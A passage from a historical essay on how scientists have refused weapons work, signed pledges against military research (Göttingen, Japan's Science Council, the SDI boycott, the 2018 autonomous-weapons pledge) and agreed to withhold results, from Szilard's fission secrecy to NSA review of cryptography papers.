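Other parts of the Soviet record count against York. He thought the 1953 bomb had no real effect on the balance of power. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, show that Soviet designers considered it a useful weapon. An aircraft could carry it, and work on it helped them towards the later design. By August 1955 they had a larger version ready to test, which had a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons and did not draw on the two-stage idea. The Soviets had begun looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before the first American test.

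If the United States had waited, then, the Soviet Union might have had the biggest bomb in the world for some months in 1955. This would hardly have endangered the United States, because the 1.8-megaton bomb used about four times as much scarce nuclear material as the two-stage design that replaced it, and the Soviets built only a handful. But York considered only the weapons themselves, not the fear they might cause. Soviet leaders boasted of a hydrogen bomb in August 1953. If the United States had had none of its own, Americans might have panicked, as they did over missiles a few years later.

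Waiting might not have achieved much either. In the best outcome, the delay would have lasted until leaders more interested in arms control had taken over on both sides, but York himself gave this much less than an even chance. According to *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005), the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that his government would never have considered the kind of agreement Fermi and Rabi proposed. The most likely benefit was a delay of perhaps two or three years in the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

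### Why only Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat, a Pole, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he wanted to deter Hitler. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year, with the German threat gone, Rotblat asked to go home.

Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He refuted it easily, because the agents had invented conversations on dates he could check. They still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. A box of all his papers vanished on the train to New York, and he sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

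Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once Germany was no longer in the race for the bomb. Many colleagues had shared his original motive but stayed. Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that the most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. The majority, he thought, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

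These are Rotblat's recollections from some forty years later, and he had been forbidden to discuss the matter with colleagues before he left. The reasons are believable, though, and most of them would have applied whatever the news from Germany. People who had joined because of Hitler had since become fascinated by the problem, come to see a second enemy, and begun to think about their careers. Rotblat did not exempt himself, writing that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

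His departure did not noticeably slow the project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. He had been ordered to keep quiet, so his leaving could not influence anyone else. His refusal was sincere and involved some personal sacrifice, but it was not a red line, because he had made no public statement beforehand and for decades hardly anyone knew what he had refused.

### Bethe refuses, then joins

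Hans Bethe both advised against the hydrogen bomb and refused to work on it. In October 1949 Teller asked him to return to Los Alamos full-time. Bethe talked it over with two fellow physicists and declined. He recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1982)* that when Oppenheimer's committee called him to testify on whether the bomb was feasible, he volunteered that nobody should build it. After Truman decided to pursue the bomb, Bethe argued against it publicly. Garwin and Gottfried quote his warning that in a hydrogen-bomb war Americans would lose "all our liberties and human values" as well as many lives.

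By the summer of 1950, Bethe was working on the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory connects his change of mind with the outbreak of the Korean War that June. Bethe testified under oath in 1954 that his "main motive" was the hope of proving such a bomb impossible, which would have made both the United States and the Soviet Union safer than any weapon could. The two explanations are compatible, since the war may have prompted him to join the work when he did, even if he hoped to prove the bomb impossible.

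Showing that one design would fail was an odd way to oppose a weapon, because another might work and the failure helped the designers see where to look next. Bethe was pleased when Ulam's calculations went against Teller's design, but he also believed that Teller's despair over these failures drove him to the idea that worked.

The new design removed Bethe's reason for being at the laboratory, but he stayed and took on a larger role. He thought that if the bomb was possible, the Soviets would find the same answer, and he felt that the United States "should have that first". Between 1951 and 1953 he worked at the laboratory for over a year in all, leading one of its theoretical groups. In 1954 he still called the hydrogen bomb a calamity, but thought that once a country was in a race it had to try to win.

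He also gave a reason unrelated to the Soviet Union in a 1968 interview quoted in *Bethe, Hans*, an encyclopedia entry: "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would." He added that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

Los Alamos could replace ordinary staff who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. Universities had been training physicists in unprecedented numbers since the war, and the laboratory's theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950, the year Hans Bethe first stayed away from the project. When Bethe visited that April to defend the advisers' view that the bomb should not be developed, he met "almost universal hostility". Edward Teller recalled for Web of Stories that Enrico Fermi had also said he would not work on the bomb, but by that summer Fermi was helping Stanislaw Ulam with the calculations.

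A scientist who refuses weapons work can even be replaced by someone worse. In 1944 Edward Teller declined to run the detailed calculations for the atomic bomb's implosion, though not for reasons of conscience. Los Alamos brought in British scientists, partly to fill the gap, and one of them was Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy.

Refusal has more effect when many people leave at once. In 1946 the theoretical division shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight, and Bethe described the laboratory as "very weak". Nearly all who left went back to teaching and open research, and few meant it as a protest, but their departure weakened the American weapons programme far more than Rotblat's had.

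Bethe was harder to replace than his remark implies. A younger physicist could have done many of his calculations, but would not have brought the project the support of a famous opponent. Bethe recalled that Teller wanted him to present the new design to Oppenheimer's committee in 1951, because Teller expected its members to listen more readily to Bethe. Bethe's memory of who gave the main presentation was unreliable. In the 1982 interview he said that he had, but in the article he published that year he said that Teller had.

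A researcher who refuses to work on a weapon can be replaced, but successful advice against the weapon avoids this problem. When President Nixon accepted the case against biological weapons made by the biologist Matthew Meselson and others, he closed the programme, so there was no job left for a replacement to take. But governments can also choose their advisers. In 1949, when Truman was advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, Teller and several eminent Berkeley physicists supported it.

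Bethe apparently refused in private, and his public statements were about what the country should do, so he broke no red line by joining the work. If he had publicly sworn it off, joining would have counted as withdrawing a red line rather than breaking it, because he openly explained why he changed his mind. In 1995, aged 88, he called on scientists in all countries to stop working on nuclear weapons and said they could still influence events "by withholding their skills".

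### Did Heisenberg's group refuse?

The most famous supposed refusal, by Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues to build an atomic bomb for Hitler, may never have happened. After the war, a story spread that they could have built one and chose not to. Robert Jungk popularised it in the 1950s in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, and Thomas Powers defended a version of it in *Heisenberg's War* (1993).

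Unusually good evidence is available to test this claim. In the summer of 1945 the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and hid microphones in the rooms. The transcripts, which the government released in 1992, record what the men said to one another when they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August.

Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the Americans had used an atomic bomb. That evening he told Otto Hahn, the chemist who had helped discover fission, that such a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. If Heisenberg had secretly worked out how to build a bomb and kept the answer from the Nazis, he should have known that it needed far less than a ton.

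That same night, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague, suggested that the physicists had failed because they had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe this, though he was thankful that they had failed. Heisenberg gave a more practical reason, saying that in 1942 they would not have dared to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Max von Laue, who was interned with them, wrote in 1959 that he had heard nobody mention an ethical point of view in these discussions.

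The Farm Hall transcripts do not show that Heisenberg decided to hold back, though he may well have felt relief, and even some reluctance during the war. About a week after the news of Hiroshima, he gave his colleagues a lecture that explained the bomb far better than his first attempt had. Powers's side can argue that this might mean he had understood it all along. But a week was long enough for him to start afresh, especially once he knew that a bomb was possible. Frisch and Peierls had needed only a few days for their calculation in 1940.

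Even if the claim were true, the refusal would not count as a red line, because nobody stated it at the time. Outsiders could not have told a physicist who was quietly holding back from one who was stuck. Speaking out under Hitler would have been extremely dangerous, so the silence is excusable, but it leaves historians with no commitment to check. Rotblat also kept quiet, but he left the project on a date that is not in doubt.

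Germany had driven out many of its best physicists, so a refusal by the few who remained might have done more to stop a bomb than any resignation from Los Alamos. But a secret refusal could not reassure the Allies, who kept racing to build a bomb before Germany did until they captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having one.

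## Signed pledges and institutional rules against military work

A collective pledge is a public promise by many people or a whole institution not to take part in some kind of work. It binds the people who sign it, unlike a petition such as Szilard's in 1945.

Collecting more signatures can make a pledge harder to work around, but only if few capable people are left who haven't signed. If 10,000 people could do a job that needs 200, 7,000 signatures still leave 3,000 candidates. If only 30 people in a country could lead the job, 18 signatures might stop it. Even without causing a labour shortage, a pledge can hurt a project by making it look foolish or disreputable to the politicians who fund it.

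An institution's rule applies even to researchers who never signed a pledge. A university can refuse to submit a grant application, whatever the applicant thinks. But a national academy usually employs few researchers, so it can do little more than tell researchers how to behave.

### Eighteen West German physicists

In 1956 West Germans began to argue over whether their new army, the Bundeswehr, should have tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant mainly for use against troops. Physicists on the government's nuclear commission, including Otto Hahn and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, first tried to stop the plan in private, as the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"* recounts. When that failed, 18 physicists and chemists publicly declared their opposition on 12 April 1957.

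Much of the signers' declaration was advice. The English text in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto* warns that each tactical nuclear weapon would be about as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb, and recommends that a small country like West Germany give up nuclear weapons of every kind. The pledge itself is one sentence, with no release clause or expiry date. In the translation of Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957), *Göttingen Declaration*, it says that none of the signers would take part in "the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons".

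Six of the signers, including Heisenberg, had been at Farm Hall. The Alsos mission had found another signer, Rudolf Fleischmann, in Strasbourg. Whatever these men had intended during the war, others could now check whether they kept their promise.

Chancellor Konrad Adenauer was annoyed, but within days he met several of the scientists. The government then stated that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons and therefore had no reason to ask the scientists for help. In 1954 it had already renounced making them on its own soil. It wanted American weapons, which did not require German physicists. In March 1958 parliament voted to equip the Bundeswehr to deliver nuclear weapons, with the warheads remaining in American hands.

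The government had no open programme to build a German bomb, so Steve Nadis (1988) gave the declaration too much credit when he wrote in *After the Boycott* that it "completely killed the program". The pledge came closest to being tested in 1957 and 1958, when the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, secretly negotiated with France and Italy over making nuclear weapons jointly. Charles de Gaulle ended those talks after he returned to power in France, before anyone needed to recruit the signers. None of the 18 is known to have broken the pledge by working on nuclear weapons afterwards, but the government rejected much of their advice.

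The rival-state argument did little to sway the 18 signatories. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb helped to keep the peace, but American forces supplied that fear whether or not German physicists took part. Keeping the pledge also suited their profession, since physicists who hoped to build reactors had good reason to keep away from bombs. The declaration calls for the peaceful use of atomic energy, and Robert Lorenz's dissertation on the 18 finds varied motives among them and discusses the manifesto as public relations for nuclear physics.

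### The Science Council of Japan

The Japanese state set up the Science Council of Japan in 1949 to represent the country's researchers. In 1950 the Council vowed that scientists would never engage in research for war, out of remorse for their part in the Second World War. It issued a second statement in 1967, against research for "military purposes", after news that the US military had helped the Physical Society of Japan pay for an international conference. According to The Japan Times (2017), the Council's 210 members represented some 840,000 researchers, hardly any of whom had signed anything. The Council could not punish researchers who ignored its statements.

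In 2015 Japan's defence ministry opened a fund for basic research that might later prove useful to defence. The Science Council of Japan responded in March 2017 with its *Statement on Research for Military Security*, which affirmed the two earlier statements and objected that the fund sought results useful for defence equipment and that ministry officials, not outside experts, oversaw the work. The statement asked each university to set up its own review of whether such proposals were technically and ethically appropriate, but did not tell researchers to refuse the money. This left the decision to institutions that needed research grants.

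The fund's terms meet some of these objections. *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) reports that under these terms the ministry does not restrict publication, give researchers secret information, classify their results or interfere in the research. Supporters can argue that such open work is hardly military research. The Council's answer is that the fund's stated purpose is to help develop future defence equipment.

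| Fiscal year | University applications | All applications | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 109 | 0.3 |
| 2016 | 23 | 44 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 22 | 104 | 11.0 |
| 2018 | 12 | 73 | 10.1 |
| 2019 | 9 | 101 | 10.1 |
| 2020 | 9 | 120 | 9.5 |
| 2021 | 12 | 91 | 10.1 |
| 2022 | 11 | 102 | 10.1 |
| 2023 | 23 | 119 | 11.2 |
| 2024 | 44 | 203 | 10.4 |
| 2025 | 123 | 340 | 11.4 |
| 2026 | 291 | 560 | 12.9 |

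The application figures up to 2025 come from the Ministry of Defence's *Applications for Fiscal 2025* (2025), and the budgets from the ministry's outline of the fund. The 2026 figures come from the Kyodo news agency, as relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). The Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (2026), which opposes the fund, gives the same number of university applications.

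The Council's opposition seems to have mattered for several years. Between 2016 and 2017 the budget grew eighteenfold and total applications more than doubled, yet universities submitted one fewer application than the year before, and by 2019 they submitted only nine. The 2017 statement cannot explain the whole decline, because the steepest fall, from 58 to 23, came in 2016. But companies and public institutes applied far more often once the budget grew, so universities probably had their own reasons for holding back.

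After 2022, Japanese universities stopped holding back from defence research. In July 2022, the president of the Science Council of Japan told the government that it was no longer practical to separate research with military uses from research without them. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Japan was planning a large increase in defence spending. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities 'cautiously commit' to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to financial pressure and shifting attitudes, while the defence ministry credits its own promotion of its research fund. In 2025 the ministry also began to subsidise projects that researchers direct themselves, which are easier to defend to colleagues than commissioned work.

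In October 2026 the ministry chose 47 projects, 30 of them led by university researchers. Eleven universities won money for the first time, including Nagoya, Osaka and Keio. In its notice on the 2026 round, Nagoya had told staff to contact its research safety office about three weeks before joining a bid. The Council had asked universities to scrutinise such proposals, but they could still approve them afterwards.

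In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six scholars the Council had nominated, which began a long dispute over its independence. In June 2025 parliament passed a law that turns the Council from a state body into a separate corporation from October 2026. Under the law, the Council chooses its own members, who will number 250, but the prime minister appoints its auditors and the committee that evaluates its work. The government presented this as greater independence, while critics expected the supervision to make the Council more timid.

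The law did not change the three statements, and it did not cause the rush for defence money. Applications for 2025 had already nearly tripled when they closed on 21 May, three weeks before the law passed. The Council never took up military research, but a growing number of the researchers it claimed to speak for bypassed its red line by applying to do it.

### The boycott of Star Wars money

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme on shooting down missiles, partly from space. The Pentagon created an office to bring universities into the programme, and the office's recruiting provoked a boycott.

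David Wright, a young physicist at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started the campaign in May 1985, Physics Today reported that July. They soon joined forces with John Kogut and Michael Weissman, two University of Illinois physicists who were circulating a similar text. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text preserved by the American Physical Society (APS). The pledge's stated reason was that researchers who took part would lend their institutions' names to a dubious programme just as it was seeking support in Congress.

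Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986) reported that about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge by mid-May 1986. Nadis put the eventual American total at more than 7,000, including 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's 20 highest-rated physics departments. Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* (1987) reported that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments that promoters approached had signed a British version.

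The boycott could never have deprived SDI of the labour it needed. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that universities held only 1.9 per cent of the contract money it could categorise for 1985, or $18.6 million out of $959 million. Large companies held most of the rest. James Ionson, who ran the Pentagon's university office, remarked that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one." The programme's budget doubled from $1.4 billion in 1985 to $2.8 billion in 1986, while scientists were signing the pledge.

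The boycott probably did more damage in Congress. In 1986 SDI's director, General James Abrahamson, admitted that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact", although a spokesman for the programme insisted a year later that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". Congressional staff told Nadis, who sympathised with the boycott, that it had weakened support for SDI, though one aide could not separate its effect from that of other scientific criticism, which was plentiful. In 1987, for example, a study by the American Physical Society estimated that researchers would need at least ten years of hard work to find out whether lasers and similar weapons could ever defend the country effectively.

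Signers ran some risk of losing Pentagon funding. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who publicly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. Many physicists held other Pentagon grants, so they had reason to take the threat seriously.

Some opponents of SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about the programme's goals but urged caution about restricting research or putting pressure on colleagues. Cornell allowed researchers to seek SDI money but required applicants to state that the university did not permit classified work and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. This partly addressed the signers' worry about lending prestige to SDI and left individuals free to choose. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI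 Work on Campus* that J. R. Shealy, a Cornell engineer, used SDI funds to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

Nobody kept a public record of whether all 7,000 signers honored their pledge, but no large defection became known. Companies, government laboratories and willing academics did the work instead. The government ended SDI in 1993 without deploying a shield. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the technical problems had proved as hard as the physicists had warned.

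### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

On 18 July 2018, at an AI conference in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, announced a pledge against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The institute (2018) reported that over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. Earlier open letters had asked the United Nations to act, but DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) noted that this pledge bound the signers themselves.

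The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* calls for laws against such weapons. Until those laws exist, signers promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of the weapons. The promise is broad, but the pledge has no procedure for deciding what counts as support and no penalty for breaking it. It also doesn't bind some companies closely tied to its signers. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, but its parent company, Google, did not. Elon Musk signed as an individual, but SpaceX and Tesla, which he led, did not.

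Most signers have given up nothing to keep the promise. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, for example, are professors whose careers never depended on weapons contracts. Signers whose companies sold AI to governments did have business to lose, and in 2026 the Pentagon invited those companies to compete in a $100 million prize contest.

The contest was for software that would let a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. Bloomberg reported in February that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI had entered, and that OpenAI was supporting another company's bid. Google had also entered and advanced, but on 11 February it told the government that it was withdrawing. It officially cited a lack of resources. Internal records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* (2026).

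Whether Musk's companies broke the pledge depends on how much the swarm does by itself. The drones fall outside the pledge's definition if a person picks every target and the software only turns words into flight instructions. But if a commander gives a general order and the drones choose what to hit, entering the contest means helping to develop the kind of weapon Musk promised not to support. Public accounts of the contest do not make clear which is the case. The Future of Life Institute still lists Musk as a signatory, so he does not appear to have withdrawn.

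Google's exit is the best evidence that anyone with something to lose acted as the pledge requires, though the company did not give the pledge as its reason. A year earlier it had dropped its published ban on weapons work, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations, as Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported. Google cannot see what happens on those networks, so DeepMind cannot tell whether its technology is being used for the weapons it pledged not to support.

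The laws the signers asked for do not yet exist. Delegates at UN talks in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding.

### Did the signers ever have to choose?

People are more willing to sign a pledge when keeping it wouldn't threaten their livelihood. Physicists in government and industrial laboratories who opposed SDI seldom controlled where their funding came from, so instead of a pledge they wrote a letter to Congress, which more than 2,100 people signed. For some of these physicists, a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. University scientists, by contrast, could turn down one sponsor and apply to another. Rebecca Slayton argues in *Discursive Choices* that the boycott's organisers challenged military research on campus while shaping identities that still fitted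 existing institutions.

Joining the boycott required more than disapproving of SDI. A survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists in 1986 found that 54 per cent thought SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed. Yet 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it, which was much of what universities stood to gain. Many physicists who disliked SDI would evidently have accepted the grants that the signers turned down.

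On the whole, though, these pledges lasted because few signers had to choose between the promise and something they badly needed. The West German government never asked the 18 German signers to build a bomb. Japanese universities did face such a choice from 2015, and they mostly held out for as long as they could manage without military funding. Most of the 2018 signers will never receive an offer from a defence ministry.

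The wording of the pledges and rules also mattered. An American physicist knew what "SDI funds" were, because the application named the programme. A Japanese engineer offered defence money for medical research could sincerely deny that it was research for war, and an AI company can say much the same about a general-purpose model. Japan's defence ministry plans to commission weapons research from universities from fiscal 2027, Shimbun Akahata reported on 26 November 2026, and universities that accept may find that denial harder to make.

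## Agreements to withhold results

In a withholding agreement, researchers continue their work but keep the findings from a rival or from the public. They give up less than the Göttingen signers did, because they agree only not to publish, and often only for a time. But a single outsider who publishes the same finding can defeat the agreement.

Suppose ten laboratories could each make a discovery, and each has a 90 per cent chance of withholding it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold it is about 35 per cent. With three laboratories, it is 73 per cent. In practice, laboratories also watch one another. Scientists get credit for publishing first, so a group that expects another to publish has a strong reason to hurry. An agreement to withhold results therefore needs nearly every laboratory that could make the discovery to take part and trust the others.

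### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard had wanted such an agreement since 1935, four years before anyone knew of nuclear fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard suggested that year that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought his idea of a nuclear chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering at the time.

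News of fission reached Leo Szilard in New York in January 1939. If a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, those neutrons might split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted that fission would release enough neutrons for this. He answered "Nuts!" when Szilard proposed secrecy.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose laboratory was one of the few able to look for the neutrons. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said he had told Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish if the neutrons existed. The letter was more tentative. He wrote that some physicists in New York were worried but had agreed on nothing, and that a cable might follow. Fermi also wrote to Paris two days later, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed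 that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

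On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. The French were the main group that had not agreed.

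Joliot-Curie and his two collaborators had several reasons to refuse. They disliked secrecy on principle. They hoped to develop nuclear power and needed the scientific credit to raise money for it. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. They replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American press service had already reported neutrons from uranium. They had misunderstood the report, which concerned stray neutrons that appear seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this, but Joliot-Curie cabled back that he would publish.

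Szilard thought the Americans should keep withholding their results even though Joliot-Curie was publishing his. He reasoned that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join them, because they could read his results without sharing their own. But the French could do the experiments themselves, and each month of American silence would have given them more of the credit, and Columbia released its papers.

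On 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it. The French had bypassed Szilard's agreement, and the Americans then openly withdrew from it.

### Breit's committee

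After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept publishing on it. The US government declined to intervene. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that physicists censor themselves.

Acting on his own, Szilard withheld his paper on how a reactor might work and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. He also noticed that secrecy hurts a young physicist more than a famous one, and suggested a fund to compensate those who gave up publications.

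In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published a description of the first step towards making plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist newly elected to the National Academy of Sciences, was writing to journal editors to propose voluntary review. (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of the bomb project, dates his proposal to April.) Under this plan, editors sent papers on fission to his committee, whose members circulated them by post, cleared the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

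Within weeks the committee controlled what Americans published on fission. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The fall of France changed many minds, and Breit's plan was also better designed than Szilard's. It needed the cooperation of a handful of editors, who handled almost every important American physics paper, rather than of every physicist. Breit could also write on behalf of the National Academy, while Szilard had no post.

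The Academy later announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, TIME reported, and the *Physical Review* had so little new work to print that it went from two issues a month to one. The physicists had kept their agreement, but after the army took charge of the bomb project in 1942, military rules replaced their own and they no longer decided what was withheld or for how long. By April 1946 the release of withheld work depended on the army, and APS News (2024) describes a statement that the army was ready to relax its restrictions where national security allowed. That year Congress made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment it was created, even by a private scientist with no government money.

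### Did the silence mislead Germany?

The strongest claim for this agreement concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who had allowed the 1939 papers to be published, this time took Szilard's side.

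In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure for carbon's absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the wartime results with modern data, and its findings make this much less likely. Bothe did overestimate absorption by about a fifth, because he used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, but the Americans used nearly the same wrong value. The bigger problem was impurities in the German graphite. The best that Siemens could supply contained the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons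 very strongly, compared with 1.4 in the purest American graphite, made in 1942 for the first reactor. Even after correction, the Siemens graphite's absorption was almost exactly the most that a German theorist had calculated a reactor could tolerate, so a working reactor would have been impractically large.

The Germans also found the impurities themselves. Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged that Bothe's sample was impure but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans managed it largely because a Pennsylvania oil company happened to produce unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite. Siemens had used American coke too, but the imports stopped in January 1940, about three months before Fermi and Anderson had results they could withhold.

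Publication could still have helped Germany a little. Fermi's figure matched one that Heisenberg had predicted in 1939, so German physicists who read it would have suspected at once that Bothe's graphite was impure, and might have started looking for purer graphite a year earlier. It would have been hard to get, because Germany was too short of coke to make enough steel. The secrecy also hindered the Allies, since British physicists went on regarding carbon as an unlikely moderator. The case for withholding Turner's paper is stronger because it described the easiest route to a bomb, although nobody can show that Germany would have followed it.

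### Flerov notices the gap

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, was a lieutenant in the Red Army in 1942. He searched foreign journals for recent work on fission and found none, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that Western physicists were secretly building a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme.

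Flerov was right about the Americans and British, but he was not Stalin's only source. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says Soviet intelligence had reported the American and British efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 as intelligence confirmed the Western work. His letter probably reinforced what spies had already reported.

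Even so, he had worked out from a library what the Allies were spending a fortune to hide. When a whole field that has been publishing eagerly stops, outsiders can guess why. Peierls, by contrast, had been reassured because German papers kept appearing steadily. An agreement to withhold results stays hidden only if its members keep publishing enough harmless work to look normal. Breit's committee cleared some papers for publication, but evidently too few to give that impression.

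### Cryptographers and the NSA

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign messages and protects American ones, did almost all the advanced research on codes in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met set up a secret code over an open line. The NSA accepted that they had used no classified material, but it regarded the technique itself as classified.

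In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute, which was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that publishing on the subject might break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

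Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised the university would defend Hellman, but added that it could not go to jail for him. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) describes how Hellman presented his two students' papers that October, with the students beside him on stage, because a professor could better withstand a long court case. Nobody prosecuted them.

The government did act against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. His university applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to tell nobody but federal agents how it worked, or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. After a public outcry, the office lifted the order in June 1978.

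Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research. An internal NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival", since Congress wanted fewer controls on trade. He then appealed publicly to researchers. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published by Technology's Stories, quotes a speech in which he said that others feared the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little." By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules to publications would be unconstitutional. Inman had no reliable way to compel researchers, so he needed their consent.

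In 1980 the American Council on Education, a universities' association, set up a nine-member group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, and in 1981 it proposed a trial in which both taking part and complying with the NSA's requests would be voluntary. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three.

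Davida was the only member to dissent. He opposed any restraint, doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge of working systems, and feared that the voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

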